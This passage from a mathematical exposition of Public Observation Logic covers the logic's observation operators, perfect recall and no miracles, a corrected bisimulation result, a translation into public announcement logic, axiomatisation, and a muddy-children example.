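M,s \models [\pi]\varphi &\iff M|_w,s \models \varphi \text{ for every } w \in L(\pi)\cap Pre(Exp(s)), \\
M,s \models \langle\pi\rangle\varphi &\iff M|_w,s \models \varphi \text{ for some } w \in L(\pi)\cap Pre(Exp(s)).
\end{aligned}
$$

The word $w$ must be a complete word of $L(\pi)$, but it can be just the beginning of an observation that agents expect at $s$. In the greeting model, the man is Dutch-related at world $s$, where $p_D$ is true and the expression is $aba$. At world $t$, $p_D$ is false and the expression is $ab$. The onlooker $O$ cannot distinguish the two worlds. The formula $\langle ab\rangle\top$ is true at $s$ even though $ab$ is not a complete greeting there. If the definition also required $w$ to be a complete expected observation, we could not ask what the onlooker knows halfway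 through a greeting.

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues ask exactly that with the formula

$$M,s \models [ab](\neg K_O\, p_D \wedge [a]K_O\, p_D).$$

The outer operator updates the model with $ab$, which keeps both worlds, so the onlooker doesn't know $p_D$. The inner operator then updates the result with another $a$. This deletes $t$, and the onlooker now knows $p_D$.

A formula of the form $[\pi]\varphi$ is easy to misread because it is true by default where none of the words in $L(\pi)$ can occur. Ghosh and colleagues give a formula for the border drone that is meant to say the drone can recognise the second territory by a larch ($l$), but it has a stray cedar ($c$) at the end: $\langle (s^*p^*lf^*)c\rangle K_d T_2$. Neither territory has both trees, so the formula is false everywhere. With square brackets it would be true everywhere, even over the first territory. Without the $c$, the angle-bracket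 formula is true over the second territory, as intended.

For a single word $w$ there is only one updated model, so $[w]\varphi$ and $\langle w\rangle\varphi$ differ only at worlds where $w$ cannot occur. The formula $\langle w\rangle\top$ is true exactly where $w$ can occur, and $[w]\bot$ is true exactly where it can't.

Longer expressions break up into shorter ones. With $\leftrightarrow$ for "if and only if", the following hold at every world of every model:

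$$
\begin{aligned}
\langle\pi\cdot\pi'\rangle\varphi &\leftrightarrow \langle\pi\rangle\langle\pi'\rangle\varphi \\
\langle\pi+\pi'\rangle\varphi &\leftrightarrow \langle\pi\rangle\varphi \vee \langle\pi'\rangle\varphi \\
\langle\pi^*\rangle\varphi &\leftrightarrow \varphi \vee \langle\pi\rangle\langle\pi^*\rangle\varphi
\end{aligned}
$$

### Four kinds of question

The farming drone model of Chakraborty and colleagues is useful for trying out questions. The full model has three worlds. At world $s$, the drone is looking for water and moves up and right, with at most one wrong step. In the second world, it is looking for power and moves down and left, also with at most one wrong step. In the third, it patrols in clockwise squares, described by the expression $(\textit{right}^+\cdot\textit{down}^+\cdot\textit{left}^+\cdot\textit{up}^+)^*$, where $\pi^+$ stands for one or more repetitions of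 $\pi$. Agent 1 cannot tell any of the three worlds apart. Agent 2 can tell whether the drone is patrolling, but cannot distinguish the water world from the power world.

In the formulas below, $\Sigma$ is short for a choice between all four moves, and $\pi^k$ is short for $\pi$ repeated $k$ times. The answers are for world $s$.

| Question | Formula | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does agent 1 know, after two moves right, that the drone wants water? | $\langle\textit{right}\cdot\textit{right}\rangle K_1\textit{water}$ | No |
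| Could any sequence of moves reveal it to agent 1? | $\langle\Sigma^*\rangle K_1\textit{water}$ | Yes, for example right, up |
| Is it certain that down and left moves alone won't reveal it to agent 1? | $[(\textit{down}+\textit{left})^*]\neg K_1\textit{water}$ | Yes |
| Within four moves, could agent 2 know it while agent 1 still thinks the drone may be patrolling? | $\langle(\Sigma+\varepsilon)^4\rangle(K_2\textit{water}\wedge\hat{K}_1\textit{patrol})$ | Yes, for example right, right |

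A drone looking for power wouldn't move right twice, because that would be one wrong step too many, but a patrol may begin that way. Agent 2 therefore knows that the drone is looking for water, but agent 1 doesn't know this. Moving right and then up also rules out a patrol, because a drone flying a clockwise square turns down after going right. A drone looking for water makes at most one move down or left, and after such a move it could equally be looking for power.

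The $\varepsilon$ in the last formula lets the sequence be shorter than four moves, whereas $\Sigma^4$ covers only sequences of exactly four. Chakraborty and colleagues leave it out when they want to say that agent 1 cannot learn about the water within two moves but can with three:

$$[\Sigma^2]\neg K_1\textit{water} \wedge \langle\Sigma^3\rangle K_1\textit{water}.$$

The omission is harmless here because an agent who knew after one move would still know after two, and a drone looking for water can always make another move. In a model that may end after one event, the first half of the formula could be vacuously true even though that event reveals the secret. However, the formula is false for the expressions in the paper, because right and up already reveal the water in two moves.

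One can also restrict a question to some of the observations. For the driver who wonders whether she is in France ($f$), Chakraborty and colleagues write $[g^*]\neg(K_T f \vee K_T\neg f)$ to say that she can never find out from green lights alone. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues write $[\Sigma^*\cdot a\cdot\Sigma^*]K_i\varphi$ to say that agent $i$ knows $\varphi$ after any sequence of observations that includes $a$. The formula $[\Sigma^*]\neg K_T\neg f$ means that the driver can never discover that she is outside France, and it is true at both worlds of the original traffic-light model.

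Chakraborty and colleagues connect the existence questions with epistemic planning, the search for a plan after which certain agents know certain things and others don't. The expression $\pi$ describes the plans to search. But $\langle\pi\rangle\varphi$ only means that a suitable sequence can occur. POL doesn't represent who chooses the moves, so the formula doesn't show that anyone can bring the result about. The questions also differ in how much computation they take.

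### Principles that hold in every model

Three principles follow directly from the definition of the update.

An update does not change which propositions are true at each surviving world. The formula $\neg p \wedge \langle a\rangle p$ is therefore unsatisfiable, meaning that it is false at every world of every model. In the greeting model, for instance, $p_D$ is false at $t$ both before and after the first kiss.

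The same is true of any formula built from propositions with "not" and "and", but not of formulas about knowledge. At $s$, the formula $\neg K_O\,p_D \wedge \langle aba\rangle K_O\,p_D$ is true, since the onlooker does not know $p_D$ at first but can learn it by observing $aba$. What may happen next can also change. At $s$, a kiss on the right cheek cannot come first but can come second, so $\neg\langle b\rangle\top \wedge \langle a\rangle\langle b\rangle\top$ is true.

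**Perfect recall.** The principle is

$$\langle a\rangle\hat{K}_i\varphi \rightarrow \hat{K}_i\langle a\rangle\varphi.$$

Suppose the left side is true at $s$. Then $s$ survives $a$, and in the updated model agent $i$ cannot tell $s$ from some world $t$ where $\varphi$ is true. An update adds no worlds or links, so $t$ was already in the original model, and $i$ could not tell it from $s$ there either. Since $t$ survived, $\langle a\rangle\varphi$ was true at $t$, as the right side requires.

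As a test, let $\varphi$ be $\neg p_D$ and consider the first kiss. After the kiss, the onlooker at $s$ still considers $t$ possible, so $\langle a\rangle\hat{K}_O\neg p_D$ is true. He also considered $t$ possible before the kiss, and a kiss on the left cheek could occur at $t$, so $\hat{K}_O\langle a\rangle\neg p_D$ is also true.

Replacing $\varphi$ with $\neg\varphi$ and taking the contrapositive gives an equivalent form, $K_i[a]\varphi \rightarrow [a]K_i\varphi$. If an agent knows before $a$ that $\varphi$ will hold after it, then she knows $\varphi$ once $a$ has occurred. A forgetful driver would violate this. Suppose she sees green, amber and green, concludes that she is in France, and then sees amber. If she remembers only the latest light, she no longer knows where she is, although she knew before the amber light that she would still be in France after it.

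**No miracles.** This principle runs in the other direction:

$$\hat{K}_i\langle a\rangle\varphi \rightarrow [a]\hat{K}_i\varphi.$$

Suppose that at $s$, agent $i$ considers possible a world $t$ where $a$ can occur and $\varphi$ is true afterwards. If $a$ can also occur at $s$, the update keeps both worlds and the link between them, so the agent still considers $\varphi$ possible. An action can help an agent tell two worlds apart only if it is impossible in one of them.

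The right side needs $[a]$ rather than $\langle a\rangle$. For example, in the greeting model after two kisses, the expression is $a$ at $s$ and $\varepsilon$ at $t$. The formula $\hat{K}_O\langle a\rangle p_D$ is true at $t$, because the onlooker considers $s$ possible and a third kiss can occur there. But no third kiss can occur at $t$, so $\langle a\rangle\hat{K}_O\,p_D$ is false there and $[a]\hat{K}_O\,p_D$ is true by default.

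In their 2023 paper, Chakraborty and colleagues prove an instance of the principle by trying to build a counterexample, a world $\sigma$ where $\hat{K}_i\langle a\rangle p$ and $\langle a\rangle K_i\neg p$ are both true. The first formula requires a world $\sigma'$ that $i$ cannot tell from $\sigma$ and that survives $a$ with $p$ true. The second requires $\sigma$ to survive $a$ too, with $i$ knowing $\neg p$ afterwards. But $i$ still cannot tell $\sigma$ from $\sigma'$ after $a$, so $p$ must also be false at $\sigma'$. This contradicts the first requirement, so no such $\sigma$ exists.

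In the card game, $B$ tells $A$ his own card out of $C$'s hearing. Modeling this whisper as a single action violates the principle, because the whisper can occur in every deal, yet afterwards $A$ can tell apart two deals that he couldn't before. POL therefore cannot represent the whisper by one letter.

Perfect recall also holds with any expression $\pi$ in place of $a$. No miracles holds for any single word but not for expressions in general. It fails, for example, in the simple code with two worlds, where the sender transmits $m$ if there is a decision ($d$) and $m'$ if there isn't. Before the message, the receiver considers it possible that one of the two messages will arrive and $d$ will be false, so $\hat{K}_R\langle m+m'\rangle\neg d$ is true. If there is a decision, $m$ arrives and the receiver no longer considers $\neg d$ possible, so $[m+m']\hat{K}_R\neg d$ is false.

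For a proposition $p$, the three principles together give an exact condition for learning it from an action:

$$\langle a\rangle K_i\,p \leftrightarrow \langle a\rangle\top \wedge K_i(\langle a\rangle\top \rightarrow p).$$

The action $a$ can occur and leave $i$ knowing $p$ exactly when $a$ can occur and $i$ already knows that $a$ can occur only if $p$ is true. In the café, Jane knows that Kate would make the remark about Kathleen Ferrier only if Kate were gay, but Ann doesn't.

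Perfect recall and no miracles are also important outside POL. In *Merging frameworks for interaction*, a paper on protocols that vary between worlds, van Benthem and colleagues (2009) use them to characterise which temporal models of knowledge can come from dynamic epistemic logic. In *The Completeness for the Combination of PDL and EL with Perfect Recall*, Li (2019) takes the two principles as axioms linking one agent's knowledge with propositional dynamic logic, a logic of programs. Li proves that the resulting system is complete, meaning that every valid formula has a proof.

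Van Ditmarsch and colleagues left open the problem of finding a complete set of axioms for POL. The usual method in dynamic epistemic logic uses reduction axioms, which rewrite a formula about an update as one without the update. This method doesn't work for POL because a formula such as $\langle a\rangle\top$ depends on what agents expect, and no formula of plain epistemic logic can replace it. For new techniques, van Ditmarsch and colleagues point to *On axiomatizations of public announcement logic* (Wang and Cao, 2013), which shows that even for PAL, the common core of reduction axioms is incomplete without further axioms and rules.

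### When a greeting stops

The greeting model has no action for stopping, so the onlooker learns nothing when no third kiss comes. At $t$ the formula

$$[\Sigma^*]\neg K_O\neg p_D$$

is true, because every beginning of $ab$ is also a beginning of $aba$. Nothing that can occur at $t$ deletes $s$. In general, an observation at one world can rule out another only if the first world's prefix set contains a word that the other's lacks.

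The letter $c$ for stepping back repairs this by serving as an end marker. Once the expressions are $abac$ at $s$ and $abc$ at $t$, the formula $\langle abc\rangle K_O\neg p_D$ is true at $t$. The onlooker is also better off before anyone has kissed anyone. Consider the formula

$$K_O\langle\Sigma^*\rangle(K_O\,p_D \vee K_O\neg p_D),$$

which says that he knows that some possible observation would settle the matter. In the original model it is false at both worlds, since he cannot exclude $t$ and no observation settles the matter there. With the marker it is true at both. In fact any complete greeting now settles it, so $[\Sigma^*\cdot c](K_O\,p_D \vee K_O\neg p_D)$ is true too.

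The same repair works for any model. We choose a letter $\#$ outside the alphabet and replace each expression $\pi$ with $\pi\cdot\#$. A word $v$ is in $L(\pi)$ exactly when $v\#$ is in $Pre(\pi\cdot\#)$, so the formula $\langle v\#\rangle\top$ expresses that $v$ is a complete word, which no formula could express before.

Adding the marker also assumes that everyone notices the end at the same moment. This is plausible for a greeting but less so for traffic lights, because the complete words of $(g^*ar^*)^*$ are those that end with a finished round, and the lights do not switch off at that point.

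### When no formula can tell two worlds apart

Because POL doesn't register stopping, two worlds can have different expressions and still satisfy exactly the same formulas. This affects a theorem in the 2014 article.

Logicians compare models by means of bisimulations, relations that pair up worlds with matching properties. For epistemic models, paired worlds must have the same facts, and each agent's links from one must have counterparts from the other. POL needs a further condition, because its formulas also depend on what may occur. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues define an observation bisimulation between expectation models $M$ and $N$ as a relation $R$ such that, whenever $R$ pairs $s$ in $M$ with $s'$ in $N$:

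- The same propositions are true at $s$ and $s'$.
- $L(Exp(s)) = L(Exp'(s'))$, where $Exp'$ is the expectation function of $N$.
- If $s \sim_i t$ in $M$, then $N$ has a world $t'$ with $s' \sim_i t'$, and $R$ pairs $t$ with $t'$.
- If $s' \sim_i t'$ in $N$, then $M$ has a world $t$ with $s \sim_i t$, and $R$ pairs $t$ with $t'$.

Proposition 12 of the article states that, for finite models, some observation bisimulation pairs $s$ with $s'$ if and only if $s$ and $s'$ satisfy the same POL formulas. Paired worlds do satisfy the same formulas, but a very small example refutes the converse.

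Let $M$ have a single world $s$ with the expression $ab$, and let $N$ have a single world $s'$ with the expression $a+ab$. The same propositions are true at both. The languages $\{ab\}$ and $\{a, ab\}$ differ, so no observation bisimulation pairs $s$ with $s'$. Now compare what can still occur after each possible observation:

| Observed | Residual at $s$ | Residual at $s'$ | Prefix set of both residuals |
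|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | $ab$ | $a+ab$ | $\{\varepsilon, a, ab\}$ |
| $a$ | $b$ | $\varepsilon+b$ | $\{\varepsilon, b\}$ |
| $ab$ | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | $\{\varepsilon\}$ |

The prefix sets agree in every row. It follows that in every row the two worlds satisfy the same formulas, which one can prove by building formulas up step by step:

1. Propositions agree because the facts are the same and never change.
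2. If two formulas agree in every row, so do their negations and their conjunction.
3. Each model has only one world, so $K_i\varphi$ is true exactly when $\varphi$ is. If $\varphi$ agrees, so does $K_i\varphi$.
4. For $[\pi]\varphi$, the truth condition looks at the words that are both in $L(\pi)$ and in the prefix set. These are the same words for $s$ and $s'$, and each of them leads to the same row of the table for both. If $\varphi$ agrees in every row, so does $[\pi]\varphi$.

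The worlds $s$ and $s'$ therefore satisfy the same formulas but are not bisimilar. The only difference is that events may stop after $a$ at $s'$ but not at $s$.

The published proof goes wrong in its last step, which takes $\langle w\rangle\top$ to be true at a world exactly when $w$ is in the language of its expression. By the article's own truth definition, $w$ only has to be in the prefix set. The correction is to replace the second condition with

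$$Pre(Exp(s)) = Pre(Exp'(s')).$$

With this change, both halves hold. Suppose $R$ meets the new conditions. Paired worlds have the same prefix set, so an observation $w$ removes both or neither. If both remain, their residuals also have the same prefix set, because $v$ can follow $w$ exactly when $wv$ is in the original prefix set. So $R$ still meets the conditions between $M|_w$ and $N|_w$. It follows, again by induction on formulas, that paired worlds satisfy the same formulas.

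For the converse, let $R$ pair any two worlds that satisfy the same formulas. Paired worlds have the same propositions, and the formulas $\langle w\rangle\top$ ensure that they have the same prefix set. Suppose that $R$ pairs $s$ with $s'$ and that $s \sim_i t$, but none of the worlds $t'_1, \ldots, t'_n$ that $i$ cannot tell from $s'$ satisfies the same formulas as $t$. For each $t'_k$ there is a formula $\varphi_k$ that is true at $t$ and false at $t'_k$. The formula $\hat{K}_i(\varphi_1\wedge\cdots\wedge\varphi_n)$ is therefore true at $s$ and false at $s'$, which contradicts the pairing. The same argument works with the models exchanged. The argument requires finite models because a formula cannot join infinitely many $\varphi_k$.

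Two later proofs are consistent with the correction. Both construct a model for a given formula and assign each world an expression based on the observations it should survive. Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) use only the longest of these observations, whereas Ghosh and colleagues use all of them. For a world that should survive $\varepsilon$, $a$ and $ab$, the first method gives $ab$ and the second gives $\varepsilon + a + ab$. These expressions have different languages, but either works because the languages have the same set of prefixes.

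The original condition is correct for models with an end marker. In these models, two expressions $\pi\cdot\#$ and $\pi'\cdot\#$ have the same prefix set exactly when $L(\pi) = L(\pi')$. With the marker added to the example, the formula $\langle a\#\rangle\top$ is true at $s'$ and false at $s$.

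## How POL differs from standard epistemic logic and its relatives

POL adds only the function $Exp$ to an epistemic model, so its difference from ordinary epistemic logic is easiest to see in a model where $Exp$ rules nothing out.

### Epistemic logic as the case where anything may happen

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues treat an epistemic model as an expectation model in which every world has the expression $\Sigma^*$. Such worlds survive every observation unchanged, so $M|_w$ is always the same model as $M$. For any $\pi$ with at least one word in its language, it follows that

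$$M,s \models [\pi]\varphi \iff M|_w,s \models \varphi \text{ for every } w \in L(\pi) \iff M,s \models \varphi.$$

In such a model one can simply cross out the observation operators. The only exception is $[\emptyset]\varphi$, which is true whatever $\varphi$ is.

Agents also learn no facts if all worlds share a narrower expression, such as $ab$, because any observation that can occur leaves every world in the model. But $[\pi]\varphi$ and $\varphi$ are then not equivalent for some $\varphi$. For example, $\langle a\rangle\top$ is true at the start and false after $a$.

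Conversely, an epistemic model alone doesn't determine what an event would reveal. In the café example, suppose Jane can't tell world $s$, where Kate is gay ($g$), from world $t$, where she isn't. Let $a$ be the musical remark and $b$ some other remark. In a model $M$ where the code is in use, $s$ has the expression $a$ and $t$ has $b$. In a model $N$ without the code, both worlds have $a+b$.

The truth conditions for propositions, "not", "and" and $K_i$ never refer to $Exp$, so $M$ and $N$ agree on every formula of epistemic logic. They disagree on $\langle a\rangle\top$ at $t$, which is false in $M$ and true in $N$, and on $\langle a\rangle K_J g$ at $s$, since Jane learns something from the remark only in $M$. No epistemic formula can be equivalent to $\langle a\rangle\top$, because it would have to be false at $t$ in $M$ and true at $t$ in $N$.

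Epistemic logic is enough for reasoning about what agents know at one moment, but reasoning about what they would know after an event requires a model with some record of what the event would show.

### Observations as announcements

PAL keeps this record in the announced formula. Its update resembles POL's. Observing $a$ in POL deletes the worlds where $\langle a\rangle\top$ is false, so it keeps the same worlds as a truthful announcement that $a$ can occur. But an observation also replaces every expression with its residual, so the same letter can amount to a different announcement later. In the greeting model, the first kiss on the left cheek excludes no worlds, but the second kiss on that cheek excludes the world where the man is not Dutch-related.

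In their 2023 paper, Chakraborty and colleagues use this idea to translate the word fragment of POL, whose observation operators contain only single words, into PAL. They add a new proposition for every non-empty word $w$, written here as $q_w$, which is true where $w$ can be observed from the start. The translation $tr_w$ keeps track of the word $w$ that agents have observed so far. It leaves propositions, "not", "and" and $K_i$ as they are and replaces only the observation operators:

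$$tr_w(\langle a\rangle\varphi) = \langle !q_{wa}\rangle\, tr_{wa}(\varphi).$$

Here $\langle !\psi\rangle\varphi$ means that $\psi$ is true and that $\varphi$ holds after its announcement. Longer words need no rule of their own because $\langle ab\rangle\varphi$ is equivalent to $\langle a\rangle\langle b\rangle\varphi$. To translate a whole formula, one starts with $tr_\varepsilon$. The greeting formula

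$$\langle a\rangle\langle b\rangle(\neg K_O\,p_D \wedge \langle a\rangle K_O\,p_D)$$

becomes

$$\langle !q_a\rangle\langle !q_{ab}\rangle(\neg K_O\,p_D \wedge \langle !q_{aba}\rangle K_O\,p_D).$$

The two occurrences of $a$ become different propositions, $q_a$ and $q_{aba}$. Both $q_a$ and $q_{ab}$ are true at $s$ and $t$, so announcing them changes nothing. The proposition $q_{aba}$ is true only at $s$, so announcing it deletes $t$.

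Chakraborty and colleagues show that a formula of the word fragment is satisfiable exactly when its translation is satisfiable in PAL. For one half of the proof, take any expectation model $M$. Let $M'$ be the epistemic model with the same worlds, links and facts, in which $q_w$ is true at $s$ exactly when $w \in Pre(Exp(s))$. Let $M'_w$ be what remains of $M'$ after one deletes the worlds where $q_w$ is false, with $M'_\varepsilon = M'$. The claim is that for every world $s$ that survives $w$,

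$$M|_w,s \models \varphi \iff M'_w,s \models tr_w(\varphi).$$

The proof goes by induction on $\varphi$. Suppose that the claim holds for $\psi$ and every word, and consider $\langle a\rangle\psi$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
M|_w,s \models \langle a\rangle\psi
&\iff wa \in Pre(Exp(s)) \text{ and } M|_{wa},s \models \psi \\
&\iff q_{wa} \text{ is true at } s \text{ and } M'_{wa},s \models tr_{wa}(\psi) \\
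&\iff M'_w,s \models \langle !q_{wa}\rangle\, tr_{wa}(\psi).
\end{aligned}
$$

The last step holds because every world that allows $wa$ also allows $w$, so announcing $q_{wa}$ in $M'_w$ produces $M'_{wa}$. The $K_i\psi$ case works because $M|_w$ and $M'_w$ have the same worlds and links. The published sketch evaluates $tr_w(\varphi)$ in the whole of $M'$, where the $K_i\psi$ case would fail because after $aba$ the onlooker knows $p_D$, but $M'$ still contains the world $t$.

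The other half of the proof starts from an epistemic model that satisfies the translation and assigns an expression to each of its worlds. The paper gives each world all the words $w$ for which $q_w$ is true. This also needs a correction, because PAL allows $q_{aa}$ to be true where $q_a$ is false. Such a world would get the expression $aa$ and would therefore allow $a$, so $[a]\bot$ would be false there although its translation, $[!q_a]\bot$, is true. The correction is to include $w$ only if $q_v$ is true for every non-empty prefix $v$ of $w$. Using only $\varepsilon$ and the finitely many words mentioned in the translated formula ensures that the set has a regular expression.

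For a short, fixed series of events, PAL can replace POL with the help of extra propositions that encode the expectations.

Both logics delete worlds permanently. *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements* (2026) instead uses "believed" announcements, which keep all worlds and cut the links that lead to worlds where the announced formula is false, so one can still evaluate formulas at worlds that contradict the announcement. A similar update might help with the driver who arrives at a Swiss crossing during the second amber and sees amber and then green. The Swiss world would stay in the model, and at that world she would wrongly believe she was in France. The update wouldn't help if she first saw red, which neither world allows. All her links would disappear, and by the truth condition for $K_i$ she would believe everything, including contradictions.

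### Rewriting formulas and the search for axioms

Axiom systems for PAL, such as the one in *Dynamic Hypersequents for Public Announcement Logic* (2025), start from the S5 principles for knowledge. Reduction axioms then move each announcement inward through a formula until it disappears. For a single letter, POL has very similar principles:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\langle a\rangle p &\leftrightarrow \langle a\rangle\top \wedge p \\
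\langle a\rangle\neg\varphi &\leftrightarrow \langle a\rangle\top \wedge \neg\langle a\rangle\varphi \\
\langle a\rangle(\varphi\wedge\psi) &\leftrightarrow \langle a\rangle\varphi \wedge \langle a\rangle\psi \\
\langle a\rangle K_i\varphi &\leftrightarrow \langle a\rangle\top \wedge K_i[a]\varphi
\end{aligned}
$$

The principles for propositions, "not" and "and" hold because $a$ leads to only one updated model and does not change the facts. The principle for knowledge follows from perfect recall and no miracles. Substituting $\neg\varphi$ for $\varphi$ in the no-miracles principle and taking the contrapositive gives $\langle a\rangle K_i\varphi \rightarrow K_i[a]\varphi$. This gives the left-to-right direction, since $\langle a\rangle K_i\varphi$ also implies that $a$ can occur. For the other direction, perfect recall turns $K_i[a]\varphi$ into $[a]K_i\varphi$, which is equivalent to $\langle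 a\rangle K_i\varphi$ whenever $a$ can occur.

With these principles one can push every letter inward until it stands directly before $\top$. For example,

$$\langle a\rangle K_i\langle b\rangle\top \leftrightarrow \langle a\rangle\top \wedge K_i(\langle a\rangle\top \rightarrow \langle ab\rangle\top).$$

In the translation, the remaining formulas of the form $\langle w\rangle\top$ correspond to the propositions $q_w$. Unlike announcements in PAL, these formulas can't be rewritten further, as the café models $M$ and $N$ show.

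One has to split an expression with several words into single words before applying the principle for knowledge, because the "no miracles" property can fail for such expressions.

If the expression contains repetition, the splitting never ends:

$$\langle a^*\rangle\varphi \leftrightarrow \varphi \vee \langle a\rangle\varphi \vee \langle aa\rangle\varphi \vee \cdots$$

No other rewriting can eliminate the star in general. The formula $[a^*]\langle a\rangle\top$ means that however often $a$ has occurred, it can occur again. It is false in a model whose only world expects $a^n$, but true in a model whose only world has the same facts and expects $a^*$. The truth of a formula without the star depends only on a fixed number of upcoming letters, so such a formula has the same truth value at both worlds if $n$ is large enough. This confirms the remark by van Ditmarsch and colleagues that one cannot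 eliminate the operators $[\pi]$.

For formulas without repetition, the principles above form a complete system when combined with S5, the equivalences that split expressions and the usual rules of inference. If a formula is consistent in this system, so is its rewritten version, in which $\langle w\rangle\top$ acts as a proposition. S5 is complete, so the rewritten formula is true in some epistemic model, and the corrected construction from the translation turns that model into an expectation model.

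For full POL, no complete axiomatisation seems to have appeared since 2014. Macovei (2023), in *A Parallel Dynamic Epistemic Perspective over Muddy Children Puzzle*, lists ten axioms for POL, but without a completeness proof. They include the S5 principles and an induction axiom for repetition:

$$\varphi \wedge [\pi^*](\varphi \rightarrow [\pi]\varphi) \rightarrow [\pi^*]\varphi.$$

This means that if $\varphi$ holds now and each further round of $\pi$ preserves it, then $\varphi$ holds after any number of rounds. However, none of the ten axioms requires facts to stay the same or connects knowledge with observation. They cannot prove $p \rightarrow [a]p$, which is valid in POL, because all ten (after correcting a misprint in the axiom for choice) also hold in models where actions change facts. The natural candidate for a complete system adds the four principles for single letters to such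 a list, but whether this is sufficient remains to be shown.

Some neighbouring logics do have complete systems. Knight, Mardare and Panangaden (2011), in *An Epistemic Logic for Labelled Transition Systems*, prove completeness for a logic of agents who watch a system move between states by named actions. *Axiomatisation for an asynchronous epistemic logic with sending and receiving messages* (2025) deals with agents who may not yet have received every message. One of its axioms is

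$$[\alpha]K_a\varphi \leftrightarrow [\alpha]\bot \vee \bigwedge_{\alpha\rhd_a\beta}K_a[\beta]\varphi,$$

where $\beta$ ranges over the histories that agent $a$ must reckon with when the real history is $\alpha$. In POL everyone has seen the same events, so $\alpha$ itself is the only such history. The right side shrinks to $[\alpha]\bot \vee K_a[\alpha]\varphi$, which gives the POL principle for knowledge in its square-bracket form.

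Satisfiability for full POL is decidable, so a computer can determine whether any formula is valid without a proof system. This makes the lack of axioms less of a problem in practice.

### The muddy children

The muddy children puzzle shows a difference between PAL and POL that the translation hides. Three children, each of whom may have a muddy forehead, can see one another's foreheads but not their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any child knows if their own forehead is muddy. The children reason perfectly and answer honestly and simultaneously. If all three are muddy, no child claims to know the first two times, and all of them do the third time.

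$110$ is the world where children 1 and 2 are muddy and child 3 is clean, and the other worlds are named the same way. There are eight worlds, and child 1 cannot tell $110$ from $010$. The father's statement deletes $000$, which leaves seven.

In PAL, silence is the announcement that nobody knows their own state:

$$\psi = \bigwedge_{i=1}^{3}\neg(K_i m_i \vee K_i\neg m_i),$$

where $m_i$ means that child $i$ is muddy. One can now work out what each silence shows.

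1. With seven worlds left, $\psi$ is false at $100$. Child 1 sees two clean faces there, and $000$ is gone, so she knows that she is muddy. The same goes for $010$ and $001$. At $110$, however, child 1 still considers $010$ possible, child 2 considers $100$ possible and child 3 considers $111$ possible. The first silence therefore leaves the four worlds with at least two muddy children.
2. With four worlds left, child 1 has nothing to confuse with $110$, because $010$ is gone. So $\psi$ is now false at $110$, and likewise at $101$ and $011$. The second silence leaves only $111$.

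The children announce the same formula both times, but each announcement deletes different worlds because the formula's truth depends on what the children know at that point. The formula is false after the second silence because everybody knows by then.

In POL, the letter *no* means silence, and the letter *yes* means that at least one child speaks up. The modeler has to decide in which worlds each letter can occur. The right expression for a world with $k$ muddy children is $\textit{no}^{k-1}\cdot\textit{yes}$.

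| Muddy children | Worlds | Expression | Residual after *no* | Residual after *no*, *no* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | $\textit{yes}$ | $\emptyset$ | $\emptyset$ |
| 2 | 3 | $\textit{no}\cdot\textit{yes}$ | $\textit{yes}$ | $\emptyset$ |
| 3 | 1 | $\textit{no}\cdot\textit{no}\cdot\textit{yes}$ | $\textit{no}\cdot\textit{yes}$ | $\textit{yes}$ |

The number of worlds again goes from seven to four to one. But the exponent $k-1$ is the solution to the puzzle, and here the modeller has to put it in by hand. If the modeller wrote $\textit{no}^k\cdot\textit{yes}$ instead, the first silence would delete no worlds, and the definition of the update would provide no way to detect the error.

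POL can still be used to check a proposed model. The formula

$$[\textit{no}^*]\Big(\langle\textit{yes}\rangle\top \leftrightarrow \bigvee_{i=1}^{3}(K_i m_i \vee K_i\neg m_i)\Big)$$

says that, however long the silence has lasted, someone can speak up exactly when someone knows their own state. It is true at all seven worlds of the correct model. In the model with $\textit{no}^k\cdot\textit{yes}$, it fails at $100$ right at the start, since child 1 knows that she is muddy but the model only allows silence.

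Macovei also models the puzzle in POL, with the father's question as the only letter. The first question doubles as the statement that at least one child is muddy, and the $i$th question deletes every world with fewer than $i$ muddy children. This gives the same series of worlds, from eight to seven, four and one. But with only this letter, the model can't represent the other children's answer. At $110$, child 3 therefore cannot tell after two questions whether she is muddy, although she could work it out from that answer. According to Macovei's theorem, it takes $n+1$ questions to discover $n$ muddy children, yet by Macovei's update rule, question $n+1$ deletes every world with $n$ muddy children.

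PAL is the better choice when people's behaviour follows from what they know and the aim is to find out what that behaviour shows. POL is more suitable when the rules of behaviour are already available, especially for questions about events that may go on indefinitely, such as the one with $[\textit{no}^*]$. PAL can also be extended with unlimited repetition, but *Muddy Waters* (2025), which formalises a puzzle about gnomes in coloured hats, notes that satisfiability then becomes undecidable and that no axiomatisation is known. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that the undecidability proof relies on announcements about knowledge, like $\psi$. A letter in POL corresponds instead to announcing a basic fact $q_w$, whose truth at a world never changes.

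### Events with fixed preconditions

The action models of dynamic epistemic logic (DEL) can represent private events, such as player $B$ whispering his card to $A$. Each event has its own precondition, a formula that must be true for the event to occur. For example, $B$ can name card 2 only if he holds it, whichever epistemic model the event is applied to. A letter in POL has no precondition of its own, and its meaning depends on the protocol. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give the example of a fire, which can be a warning or a welcome.

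In the model of the secret code with four worlds, the message $m$ can occur at $v$ but not at $t$, though there is no decision at either, so no precondition about the decision alone can separate them. To represent the code in DEL, one would add a proposition $c$ for "the code is in use" and give $m$ the precondition $c \rightarrow d$. The greeting is harder to represent, because a kiss on the left cheek can come first and third but not second. One would need propositions that record how far the greeting has gone and events that change them, whereas in POL the residuals track this progress automatically.

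DEL and POL also differ in how updates affect the size of a model. Updating with an action model pairs worlds with events, so the result can be larger than the original. If some agent can't tell apart two events that can always occur, each update doubles the number of worlds. According to Ghosh, this growth is why no algorithm can solve the general problem of finding a sequence of such events that leads to a given state of knowledge. An observation in POL can only remove worlds, so the operators $\langle\pi\rangle$ can range over infinitely many sequences without the models growing.

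The 2009 paper by van Benthem and colleagues falls between the two approaches. Its protocols also vary between worlds, but they are sets of sequences of DEL events with their preconditions built in. Pacuit and Simon (2011) present another logic with protocols, for reasoning about whether agents with incomplete information can carry out a protocol and what they can achieve by it. POL doesn't address either question, and the people who act may not even be agents in the model, like the man whose greeting the onlooker watches.

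### Unfolding a model in time

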